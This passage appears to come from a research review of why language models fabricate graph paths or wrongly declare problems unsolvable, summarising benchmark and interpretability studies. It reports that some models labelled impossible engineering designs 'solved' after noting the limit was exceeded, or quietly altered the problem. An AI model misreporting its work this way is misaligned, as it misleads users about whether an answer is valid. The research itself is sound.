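*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports both rates on a task that amounts to directed reachability. A prompt lists comparisons between pairs of items, such as "X is preferred to Y", and asks whether one item is preferred to another. Each comparison is a directed edge, so the answer can be determined if a chain of comparisons leads from one item to the other. If no chain runs in either direction, the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

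The results below are for 100 items and 150 comparisons, and the existing chains have length 9. Hosseini and colleagues first asked an open question, then a multiple-choice version with the option "not enough information to decide".

| Model | Existing chains, open | Missing chains, open | Existing chains, with option | Missing chains, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
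| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

On the open question, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B overlooked most of the chains that existed, although they did much better than the other two models when no chain existed. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to searches that ended too soon. GPT-5.2 found every chain of length 3 and 80% of those of length 5. It also found every chain of length 9 when the list had only 50 comparisons.

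The same model, GPT-5.2, was nearly perfect on Tomlinson and colleagues' graphs of up to 101 nodes. Those graphs had more edges, but most targets were only a few steps from the start.

When given the option of answering that no chain exists, all four models detected every missing chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so without failing on more of the chains that existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never recognised a missing chain without the option, but with it failed on two thirds of the chains that existed. With 30 questions of each kind, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but these changes are far too large to be.

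### DeepRD, a test in which every path exists

For *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), a set of directed graphs in which the target is always reachable, so any answer of "no path" is wrong. The prompt lists the edges and asks whether there is a path between two nodes and what it is. The model must begin with yes or no, and its answer counts as correct only if it gives a complete, valid path.

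Two numbers set the difficulty of each graph. The number of branches, B, is the number of edges leaving the start. The lookahead, L, is the number of rounds of breadth-first search that a solver needs before it knows which first step is right. One of the paper's examples asks for a path from node 5 to node 6 in this graph:

5→3, 5→4, 3→6, 4→1, 2→3

Two edges leave node 5, so B is 2. The first round of the search reaches nodes 3 and 4, which doesn't determine the first step. The second round reaches node 6 through node 3, and node 1 through node 4. Node 6 is the target, so the first step must be to node 3, and the lookahead is 2.

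Lookahead can be smaller than the path's length. Suppose the path continued 6→7→8→9 and the target were 9. The third round would reach only node 7, because node 1 is a dead end. Every remaining route would then go through node 3, so the lookahead would be 3 although the path has five edges. In a chain with no branches, the lookahead is always 1. The measure comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which defined it slightly differently, as the length of the path or of the longest separate trail from the start, whichever is shorter.

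Stopping early works only when a path is guaranteed to exist. If "no path" is also a possible answer, the solver has to follow the remaining branch all the way to the target.

The generator makes a graph as follows:

1. Lay a path of L edges from the start to the target.
2. Add B − 1 false trails from the start, each about as long as the real path.
3. Attach further nodes, mostly to nodes that already have many edges. Avoid cycles, and undo any addition that changes the lookahead.
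4. Shuffle the node numbers.
5. Keep the graph only if exactly one path leads to the target, exactly B edges leave the start, and the graph isn't a relabelled copy of an earlier one.

Rameshkumar and colleagues made ten graphs for each combination of L (from 2 to 800) and B (2, 4, 8 or 16). The largest have more than 12,800 nodes. They also made chains of up to 1,536 steps.

DeepRD allows only one path to the target, so a solver that overlooks any edge on that path cannot find a solution. In a well-connected graph, a solver that misses an edge can often reach the target another way.

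### How accuracy fell

The tests covered two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The full o3 model, which cost more to run, was tested on only a small part of the set. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96% on the hardest connectivity questions in NLGraph, the earlier collection by Wang and colleagues, even though the models had to give a path. But those graphs are dense, and Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that their average lookahead is at most about 1.8.

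On DeepRD, every model's accuracy fell abruptly as lookahead grew, and eventually reached zero. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary ones did. Accuracy dropped at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller ones in graphs with many branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 gave a correct path for 10% of the graphs with two branches and for none of the others.

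The models did better on chains, where they never had to choose between branches, but they still failed when the chains were long. When the prompt listed a chain's edges in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect, so much of the difficulty was in finding the next edge in a shuffled list.

Token limits don't explain the collapse. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached them and tended to use fewer tokens at larger lookaheads, where the search should have taken more work.

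Small errors at each step could produce such a steep fall. If a model had a 1% chance of overlooking the edge it needs at each step, it would complete a path of 10 steps 90% of the time, one of 100 steps 37% of the time and one of 300 steps only 5% of the time. Real errors needn't be independent or equally likely at every step, but an error rate too low to notice on short paths can still make a model fail on most long ones.

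Rameshkumar and colleagues don't say what share of the failures were false claims that no path exists, but they do report how often answers contained invented edges. In some settings more than half did, though the reasoning models invented edges much less often. The rate generally fell as lookahead grew because models increasingly answered that there was no path or gave an incomplete one, so the drop alone doesn't show that they improved. The decline was uneven, and in branching graphs the rate rose again at the largest lookaheads.

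Problems this deep are uncommon in practice. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured real networks, including a large knowledge graph from Wikidata, and found that a lookahead of 100 was at about the 99th percentile.

### Where DeepSeek-R1 lost the path

OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, so Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's. They sampled 20 responses in which R1 answered "no path" and 20 in which it gave a wrong path, all on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300. They found three types of error:

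| Error in the reasoning | False "no path" (20) | Wrong path (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out an edge stated earlier, at an intermediate step | 15 | 13 |
| Missed a branch at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

The columns add up to more than 20 because one response could contain several errors. The paper says that three branches left the start in these graphs, but this must be a mistake, since DeepRD has no such graphs. It describes the second error as missing one of two edges at the start, which suggests that there were two branches.

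In one case, R1 looked for edges leaving node 220, found the one to node 723 and wrote that it was the only one, overlooking the edge to the other branch. After an omission like this, R1 generally searched the wrong branch correctly, reached its end and concluded that no path existed. The conclusion follows from the edges that R1 used, but the nodes it visited don't form a closed set, because the overlooked edge leads out of them.

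The same omission could also lead to a fabricated path. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 lost the real route by leaving out an edge, then reached the target through an edge it had invented. Samples of 20 are too small to give precise rates, but the gap between 2 and 16 invented edges is too wide to be chance.

*GraphWalk* (2026), a paper on models that explore graphs with software tools, describes similar omissions when models work without the tools. The models often checked a node's first few connections and gave up, although the connection they needed was in the prompt.

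### False claims in graph colouring

Invented edges played almost no part in R1's false "no path" answers, but in graph colouring they are a major cause of false claims that no valid colouring exists. The task is to give each node of an undirected graph one of k colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Adding edges makes colouring harder, and some graphs can't be coloured with k colours. With three or more colours, deciding whether a colouring exists is NP-complete, so these problems are harder in principle than reachability, though the graphs in the tests are tiny.

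In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. The main set has 500 eight-node graphs, of which 306 can be coloured with four colours and 194 can't. The models were given each problem in two forms. The "Math" form describes nodes and edges, while the "Friends" form describes people who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as their friends. In both, the model is asked whether a solution is possible and told to write "Impossible" if it isn't.

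Five attempts at each problem gave 1,530 responses on colourable graphs in each form. For almost every model, most errors were false claims that a graph couldn't be coloured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers to more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the Math form and more than 20% in the Friends form. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini made no errors in the Math form and only two in the Friends form.

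Heyman and Zylberberg then searched the models' reasoning and explanations for edges that weren't in the prompt. For each false "uncolourable" answer, they checked whether the graph would really have been uncolourable if the invented edges had existed. The share that passed this check varied greatly:

| Model and form | False "uncolourable" answers | Share of 1,530 responses | True if the invented edges were real |
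|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Friends | 16 | 1.0% | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math | 39 | 2.5% | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort, Math | 143 | 9.3% | 17 (12%) |

These shares are approximate lower bounds, because the search could miss invented edges. Even so, most of Grok's errors in that row may have had another cause.

Heyman and Zylberberg changed the graphs to test whether invented edges cause these wrong answers. They had noticed that models most often invented edges between the highest-numbered nodes, especially nodes 6 and 7. They therefore made 400 colourable graphs in which nodes 6 and 7 share a colour in every valid colouring, so an edge between them would make the graph uncolourable. They compared these with 400 colourable graphs that had the same numbers of edges but lacked this property. Nearly all the models wrongly called more graphs uncolourable in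 the first set. This is better evidence of a cause than an invented edge in the reasoning, since it depends only on final answers.

The pattern persisted in larger graphs with 12 nodes and six colours. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta got at most a few per cent of the problems wrong, and most of their errors were again false "uncolourable" claims.

The researchers had first suspected that the models were poor at exploring alternatives. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025), R1 made almost no errors on uncolourable graphs but failed on about 10.5% of the hardest colourable ones in the Math form, and o1-mini failed on about 16%. The hardest graphs were those on which a simple method that colours one node at a time, without going back, usually got stuck. But harder graphs also tended to have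 more edges. When the later study compared graphs with equal numbers of edges, R1 and o1-mini made fewer errors on the supposedly harder ones.

The earlier study also tested two wordings on four non-reasoning models. One was a question about whether a colouring was possible, and the other was an instruction to produce one or say that it was impossible. Where the results clearly differed, the models tended to do worse with the instruction, particularly on uncolourable graphs. The wording of a request can evidently make a model more or less likely to answer "impossible", even when both versions allow that answer.

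### Why one extra edge has opposite effects

A path needs edges, so adding edges to a graph can create a path but never destroy one. A colouring has to satisfy every edge, so adding edges can rule out colourings but never create one. Removing edges has the reverse effect in each case. Four nodes are enough to see this:

W→X, X→Y, Y→Z

There is a path from W to Z but none from Y to W, because Y leads only to Z. If direction is ignored, two colours are enough for this graph: red for W and Y, blue for X and Z.

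Suppose a model adds an edge Y→W that is not in the graph. It will then answer a request for a path from Y to W with Y→W, which is a fabricated path. If the task is instead to colour the graph with two colours, the model will wrongly answer that this is impossible, because the added edge leaves W, X and Y all joined to one another, and three such nodes need three colours.

Suppose instead that the model omits the edge X→Y. If asked for a path from W to Z, it will search from W, stop at X and wrongly report that no path exists. If asked for a colouring, it may give X and Y the same colour because it has left out the edge between them.

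| Misreading | Path-finding | Colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Invented edge | Fabricated path | False "impossible" |
| Forgotten edge | False "no path" | Invalid colouring |

Adding an edge to a graph can only add Hamiltonian paths, just as it can only add ordinary paths. Overlooking an opening in a maze has the same effect as forgetting an edge in a graph.

In both kinds of test, R1 falsely claimed that problems had no solution, mostly because it forgot edges in DeepRD and invented them in colouring. Heyman and Zylberberg didn't search for forgotten edges, which are harder to spot in a text than invented ones, but the small number of invalid colourings suggests that they were rarer. DeepRD's prompts can list thousands of edges, while the colouring prompts given to R1 listed at most 23, so the difference may be due to the length of the list as much as the task.

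### How much a correct "no path" shows

If a model omits half the edges of a graph that has no path to the target, its search will cover fewer nodes and still miss the target, so it will correctly answer "no path". Omitting edges therefore cannot lower the detection rate on plain reachability. That rate mainly measures whether a model avoids adding edges that don't exist or making up a whole answer. Only tests on solvable graphs can show whether it also avoids omitting edges.

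Invented edges have the opposite effect in graph colouring, where they can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. A model that often invents edges will recognise uncolourable graphs very well, because extra edges can't make such a graph colourable. R1's near-perfect detection rate in colouring is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a missing path, since inventing edges in that task would produce fabricated paths.

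The solvable graphs must also have paths as long as the searches that the infeasible ones require. If the solvable graphs had only three-step paths, a model could find all of them, answer "no path" whenever a search went past five steps, and score perfectly on both halves of the test. On the deeper infeasible graphs, it would be right even though it stopped searching before it could rule out a path.

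On Hosseini and colleagues' open questions, a model's detection rate can differ greatly from how often it is right when it says that no chain exists. Suppose half the pairs have a chain of length 9 and the other half have none, and all of GPT-5.2's failures on the pairs with a chain are false claims that none exists. Only 97 of every 180 such claims, or 54%, would then be true. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected about half as many missing chains, but it never denied one that existed, so all of its claims that no chain exists would be true.

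## Why do models produce a path instead of reporting that there is none?

Any path from A to F in the six-node example must contain an invented edge. Researchers have looked for causes of this mistake in the wording of the request, whether a model answers before it reasons, signals inside the model, its training data and the amount of work a search takes. Few of them used directed graphs that lacked the requested path, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks.

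### Does the request imply an answer?

The request "Find a path from A to F" implies that a path exists. If this wording misleads models, they should do better when asked whether there is a path. Agrawal and colleagues call the tendency to give a path anyway "positive response bias", but they didn't try both kinds of request on the same graph, so their work doesn't settle the cause.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, made a comparison of this kind outside graphs. In October 2026 they gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, in 4,860 calls. A beam collapses above a certain load and a disk bursts above a certain speed. Two independent solvers calculated each limit c, and the researchers then set the stated load or speed d at a chosen margin from it:

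m = d/c − 1

A margin of 0.3 means the design is 30% beyond its limit. The beam problem asks for four quantities, three of which don't depend on the stated load. The fourth, the bending moment that remains after loading and unloading, is undefined if the load would make the beam collapse. The model must label its whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

The table shows results for five of the models. The last column gives results for separate questions in which the models had to calculate only the limit.

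| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

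Poor arithmetic can't explain the low scores. The three lowest-scoring models had a typical error of at most 0.014% when calculating a limit, yet they missed beams that were 10% or 30% beyond collapse. However, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible design in the table.

Yang and Wang then made 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and asked about them in two ways. In one, they requested a full answer, with an instruction to decline if any quantity they asked for had no valid value. In the other, they asked only whether the stated load or speed could be reached.

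| Model | Impossible designs accepted in full answers | Of these, rejected in the feasibility question |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 21 of 40 | 21 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 20 | 6 of 6 |

On the feasibility question, both models rejected every impossible design they received and none of the possible ones, so they weren't just answering "no" more often. Gemini's full answers are harder to judge because six of its 40 calls returned nothing. A third model, GPT-6-Luna, rejected 14 of 20 impossible disks on the feasibility question, but in its full answers it also declined at least half of the possible disks.

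The feasibility question corresponds to a decision question, and the full answer to a construction request. The result shows that a model may correctly judge something impossible and still supply it when asked. The wording may not be the only cause, because the feasibility question also tells the model exactly what to check. However, inattention to the limit can't be the whole cause either. Opus 5 accepted an impossible design in 21 full answers, all labelled "solved". In 10 of these it stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit, and in five more it printed a limit below the stated value.

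In other replies, the models changed the problem without saying so. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini accepted 74 impossible designs in the original set, and in 29 of those replies the answer fitted an altered design, such as a beam with a stronger section at its middle support. OpenAI's o1-preview did something similar when it reinterpreted an impossible Blocksworld goal. The original beam problems did not state the rule for the support, but stating it raised Opus 5's rejections only from 0 to 5 out of 20. A text-matching rule classified the replies. A model from another family gave the same classification for 83 of 94, but no human checked them.

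One label covers all four quantities, so a model that answers "cannot solve" also discards three valid results. Yang and Wang thought this might be why models accept impossible beams. They predicted that Opus 5 would reject at least 30 percentage points fewer impossible beams when the request included three valid quantities than when it included none. Instead, it rejected 18 of 20 with the valid quantities and 14 of 20 without them.

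When a prompt announced one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for declining, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all of them, with no false alarms. But the same prompt led Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, to decline 16 of 20 possible beams. Answer format also had inconsistent effects. Giving each quantity its own label helped Opus 5 on the original beams but reduced its rejections on the new disks.

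How far this applies to graphs is uncertain, because an engineer can recognise an impossible beam by comparing two numbers, whereas showing that F is unreachable takes a search. The closest evidence from directed graphs is Hosseini and colleagues' test on chains of preferences, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised missing chains only when the question offered "not enough information to decide" as an option. In that test, however, the answer options varied, but models never had to produce a chain.

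### Answering "yes" before searching

Models can make up a path even when they aren't asked to produce one. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about flights, and the models made up routes. Both were 2023 versions, which didn't write out long reasoning before answering.

Each of the 500 questions lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, states that no other flights are available, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. One of the questions asks about a route from B to E, given these flights in mixed order:

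- B→F, B→M, F→K, F→D, M→J, M→I
- N→H, N→G, H→A, H→E, G→L, G→C

The first line contains every city reachable from B (F, M, K, D, J and I), and none of its flights leads to a city in the second line, so the answer is no. All the questions use this structure with different letters. The start is always at the top of one branching network, and the target is always at an end point of the other. Each has at least one flight, so checking the start or target alone isn't enough to answer.

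Because every instance is infeasible, the error rate is the share of missing routes that a model failed to detect:

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 410 of 500 (82.0%) | 442 of 500 (88.4%) |
| Of these, false flights recognised later | 396 (96.6%) | 417 (94.3%) |
| Wrong answers after a request to think step by step | 139 of 500 (27.8%) | 21 of 500 (4.2%) |
| Of these, false flights recognised later | 123 (88.5%) | 20 (95.2%) |

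For the second and fourth rows, Zhang and colleagues opened a new session, gave the model the flight list again and asked whether the flights in its route were valid. In one case, GPT-4 had given F→H→K→G→B→I as a route from F to I. Four of the five flights were on the list, but K→G was not. In the new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was no flight from K to G.

They attribute this to how language models write, with each token becoming part of the text that the model continues. On this and two other sets of questions, more than 95% of responses began with "yes" or "no", so the model almost always answered before writing out any search. After "Yes", the natural continuation is a route, and if none exists, the model can only supply one by inventing a flight.

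Zhang and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) can't decide in a single step whether two nodes of a large enough graph are connected, so its first token must sometimes be wrong. Because the argument is about what happens as graphs grow, it doesn't prove that 14 cities are too many for a single step.

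The large improvement from step-by-step reasoning is good evidence for early commitment but doesn't quite prove it, because reasoning first also gives the model a chance to search for a path. The set also contains no solvable questions, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would score just as well. Sampling less predictable tokens made almost no difference, and both models still answered between 80% and 88% of the questions incorrectly.

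Early commitment explains why a false route follows "yes", but not why the first word is "yes". Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, and the models were wrong more than 80% of the time. A simple preference for the word "yes" doesn't fit the results from another of the three sets, which asked whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers were prime, but ChatGPT answered "no" to 67.8% of the questions and GPT-4 to 74.8%.

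Each wrong answer claims that something exists: a connecting route, a factorisation of the number or, in the third set, a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college. Zhang and colleagues chose questions on which a wrong answer would lead to a claim they could check, so the experiment can't show whether models are biased towards claims of existence in general or only on questions like these. It does rule out one cause of the invented flights between the two networks. No real flight joins them in either direction, so a model can't have crossed by reading one backwards, as it can with D→C in the six-node example.

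The later recognition rates also call for some caution. Checking whether the list contains K→G takes a single look-up, while deciding whether a route exists takes a search, so a model that can do the first may not have been able to do the second. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the models wrongly rejected flights that were on the list.

Reasoning models search before they answer, which should make early commitment less of a problem, but a model can still commit too early within its reasoning. In one step-by-step response, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, then made up a flight to city C as the third. The reasoning model o1-preview still gave a full plan for 54% of impossible Blocksworld problems.

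Models may be most likely to produce a nonexistent path when asked for only a list of nodes. The first node a model writes already begins a path, and the format leaves no room to stop and say that none exists.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

GPT-4 recognised its false flights only afterwards, in a new session. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for signs that a model registers that a request is impossible before it writes anything. They studied 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using mathematics and programming questions. For instance, a model may answer 0 for cot(−540°), which is undefined, or "True" for the Python expression (1).startswith("1"), which causes an error because numbers have no startswith function.

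While a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, which one can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Du and Hu searched that space for a direction that separates impossible prompts from answerable ones:

1. Record the model's internal state at a chosen layer before it writes its answer.
2. Remove the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts vary most, since these mainly reflect topic and wording.
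3. Subtract the average of the answerable prompts from the average of the impossible ones. The result is the impossibility direction.
4. Score new prompts by how closely their states point in that direction.

A randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time, averaged over all the models and both subjects. Prompt length and difficulty don't account for this. The same method was much worse at separating hard questions from easy ones, at 61%.

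Du and Hu compared this direction with another that earlier research had linked to the refusal of harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.087, which corresponds to about 85 degrees, close to a right angle. Du and Hu conclude that the models register the impossibility, but that the signal doesn't feed into the mechanism they use for refusing, which they call a routing failure. The two directions were already nearly at right angles in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

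To test whether the signal can affect answers, they added the impossibility direction to a model's internal state while it was writing. This made Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reply to many answerable prompts as if they were invalid. The share of such replies rose 33 percentage points more in mathematics and 35 points more in programming than with a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on impossible prompts that the model had previously recognised as invalid, with differences of 38 points in mathematics and 44 in programming. Results were less consistent for the three other models tested, and with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked in mathematics. Language models labelled most of the replies.

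The low cosine is weaker evidence than it may seem, because declining a harmful request is different from saying that cot(−540°) is undefined, which is the correct answer. A more relevant comparison is with the direction that separates cases where a model pointed out the problem from cases where it answered anyway. The average cosine there was 0.40, or an angle of about 66 degrees, so recognition and behaviour are partly connected. Du and Hu also acknowledge that directions they didn't measure could control whether a model declines.

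Du and Hu tested no graphs. A few symbols are enough to show that cot(−540°), one of their examples, has no value, whereas showing that F is unreachable from A requires checking all the edges that start in {A, B, C}, and a model can't know which edges those are until it has done the search. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 had chance-level accuracy on larger graphs, which suggests that it had no usable signal of infeasibility before it searched. Du and Hu's explanation could still apply to a graph with an obvious flaw, such as a start with no outgoing edges, or to a model that finishes its search and then disregards the result. Opus 5's replies about beams look like the second case, since they state that the load is too high and then report the problem as solved, but they aren't evidence of the model's internal state.

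### What a model learns from valid paths

So far, the explanations concern how a model uses what it has found out. Training may also leave a model without any way to express that a path is missing. Zhong and colleagues, whose small models learn only from valid paths, show how this comes about in a simplified transformer with a single layer. When it chooses the next node k, it gives each candidate the score

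score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(target, k).

Training pushes M towards the adjacency matrix, so M's entry for k is high if the training paths contain an edge from the current node to k. Training also pushes V towards reachability, so V's entry for k is high if k has appeared on paths to the target. The model then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose that training has worked perfectly on the six-node graph and that every entry is exactly 0 or 1. F counts as leading to itself. The scores for the first step of two requests are then:

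| Next node | D to F | A to F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| D | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| E | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| F | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

From D to F, node E has the highest score, 2, because D has an edge to it and it leads to the target. From A to F, no node can score 2, because a node with both properties would complete a path. Four nodes tie with a score of 1. B has an edge from A but does not lead to the target, while D, E and F lead to the target but have no edge from A. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the model writes one of the nodes. If it writes D, E or F, it invents an edge. If it writes B, it faces the same choice there and again at C, so it either circles among A, B and C or leaves them by an invented edge.

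In this idealised case, the highest score is 2 if a path exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the scores are enough to tell that there is no path. But the training format doesn't include a way to answer "none".

Models learn reachability less completely in real training. If the training data contain paths from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, a standard model doesn't learn that A can reach C. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy was above 90% on pairs that the model had seen or that were one known edge away from such a pair, but about 60% on pairs two edges away. A low value in V therefore means only that the model has not seen a connection, and treating it as a sign of infeasibility would lead to false claims that no path exists.

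Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce this gap by training models to predict several nodes ahead. Their analysis shows that this helps a model learn reachability it hasn't observed directly, but can also strengthen edges that don't exist. They judge from their experiments that the benefit outweighs the risk.

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) also uses small transformers trained from scratch. It reports two further patterns that appear as training proceeds.

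Dai and colleagues call one pattern "path reuse". They built a random directed graph with 10 nodes and listed only some of its edges in each prompt, so that the model had to find a path using those edges alone. Early in training, the models often wrote paths with edges that were in the full graph but not in the prompt. They had learned the full graph first and only later began to keep to the listed edges. When the researchers used just 0.1% of the available training examples, the problem persisted however long training continued.

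Path reuse could lead a model to fabricate a path when none exists. A model that had often seen C→D in other graphs might use that edge in the six-node example, although this graph contains only D→C.

The other pattern, path compression, appears late in training in models that must rely on memory because the prompt lists no edges. If the model has often seen the sequence D→E→F, it may begin to write D→F, because D and F often occur close together. Dai and colleagues trained models on graphs with 1,000 nodes that fell into communities, or groups with many internal edges. With 50 communities, accuracy rose to 97% and then dropped to 85% as training continued. The models tended to skip nodes that linked one community to another, and deeper networks were no better at avoiding this.

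Compression alone can't explain a path to an unreachable target. It skips nodes along a real path, so the edge it invents always leads to a node that was already reachable. In the six-node example, compression could shorten A→B→C to A→C, but it could never produce an edge out of {A, B, C}. It does explain some invented edges in answers to solvable problems.

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues asked their models for a path to an unreachable target, so applying these mechanisms to infeasible requests is an inference. Extending them to commercial language models is a larger inference, because those models have read plenty of text in which something doesn't exist and can write "no path exists". For them, a more plausible explanation is that the training data contains far more worked examples with a solution than without one. Rewards given later in training may also encourage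 them to produce a path.

### The cost of ruling out every route

A search that finds the target can stop at once, whereas a search that doesn't find it has to continue until there is nothing left to examine. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a written search that makes the difference easy to count. Each time it moves to a new node, it writes one token for that node and then one token for every node in the graph, to record which it has visited and which it still has to visit. That makes seven tokens per visited node in the six-node example, plus one for the verdict:

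| Request | Nodes examined before the verdict | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A | 8 |
| A to C | A, B | 15 |
| A to F | A, B, C | 22 |

The infeasible request takes the most tokens here, but a feasible one can take about as many if the search reaches its target last. If the graph had an edge from C to F, the search from A would examine the same three nodes before reaching F and would also take 22 tokens. Searching for a path that doesn't exist takes more tokens on average than finding one that does, but about the same number in the worst case.

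The theory behind these counts uses the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a simplified model of a transformer that takes in only a fixed amount of information for each token it writes. In this simplified model, Tomlinson and colleagues show that reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges.

Two small graphs illustrate the idea of the proof. Both contain the edges P→X and Q→Y, and the question is whether P can reach T.

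| Graph | Remaining edges | Can P reach T? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X→T, Y→U | Yes |
| 2 | X→U, Y→T | No |

A model that hasn't processed the remaining edges has the same information about both graphs, so it will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The full proof replaces these short chains with long parallel ones and shows that if a model writes too few tokens, there are always two graphs with opposite answers that it can't distinguish.

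The bound therefore applies to possible and impossible requests together. It doesn't prove that "no" takes more tokens than "yes", or predict which mistake a model will make when it writes too few tokens. In the example, a model could wrongly claim that P reaches T in the second graph or wrongly deny it in the first.

The proof also establishes little about graphs of any particular size. If a model could take in only one input token and one bit of summary at each step, the proof's lower bound would be no more than one reasoning token per 144 edges, or about two tokens for a graph with 303 edges. The proof shows that a fixed limit on reasoning will fail once graphs are large enough. It assumes that real models share the information limit, and it doesn't cover models that use a program to do the search.

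GPT-5.2's token use agrees with the theory, but Tomlinson and colleagues plot it only against graph size, so their curves don't show whether the model used more tokens when the requested path didn't exist.

The computation that searching requires also doesn't fully explain fabricated paths. Proving that no path exists takes a lot of computation, but writing "no path" takes only a few tokens. Two models in Tran and Saparov's citation test, for instance, seemed to search less when they could answer "no". The computation required can explain why a model stops searching too soon, but something else must determine whether it then writes a made-up path or an unproven "no".

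### Which explanations compete and which combine

A model that fabricates a path may not have finished its search, or it may have disregarded the result. Both can't explain the same path, because a model can disregard the result only if it has already established that it can't leave {A, B, C} to reach F. Its written reasoning can sometimes show which happened. When DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong paths on large graphs, it had usually left out an edge before inventing another, which points to a faulty search. Many of Opus 5's replies about beams, however, contain the correct comparison with the limit, which suggests that it disregarded the result.

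If the wording of the request misleads a model, asking whether a path exists should be enough to prevent the error. If the model instead commits to an answer too early, reasoning first should help. In the flight experiment, changing the question wasn't enough, but reasoning first helped a great deal. In the beam problems, changing the question was enough for Opus 5, even though the model could already calculate the limit. The main cause may differ between models of 2023 and those of 2026, or between graphs and engineering.

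Most of the other explanations can work together. A request that presupposes a path may lead a model to start writing one before it has searched, and edges remembered from other graphs may then supply the missing step. This is more likely when the search takes many steps, because a model that stops early has no complete list of reachable nodes to check the path against.

The evidence from infeasible directed graphs themselves is uneven:

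| Explanation | Tests on infeasible directed graphs |
|---|---|
| The request implies an answer | Hosseini and colleagues varied the options in questions about chains of preferences, but didn't compare a decision question with a construction request |
| Early commitment | Zhang and colleagues tested it directly, on two models from 2023 and one graph structure |
| Recognition doesn't govern the answer | Zhang and colleagues' models later recognised their false flights, but Du and Hu measured internal signals only for mathematics and code |
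| Training on valid paths only | None: Zhong and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used reachable targets |
| The cost of a negative answer | Tomlinson and colleagues limited GPT-5.2's reasoning on decision questions, with solvable and infeasible graphs combined |

A single experiment could separate several of these explanations. It would give the same model matched pairs of solvable and infeasible graphs, presenting each graph as both a decision question and a construction request, with and without reasoning before the answer. If the wording of the request is the main cause, fabricated paths should be common only with construction requests. If early commitment is the main cause, they should be common with both kinds of request, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. If an unfinished search is a cause, they should become more frequent as the closed set grows, even when the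 model reasons first. The solvable graphs would show whether any reduction in fabricated paths came with more false claims that no path exists.

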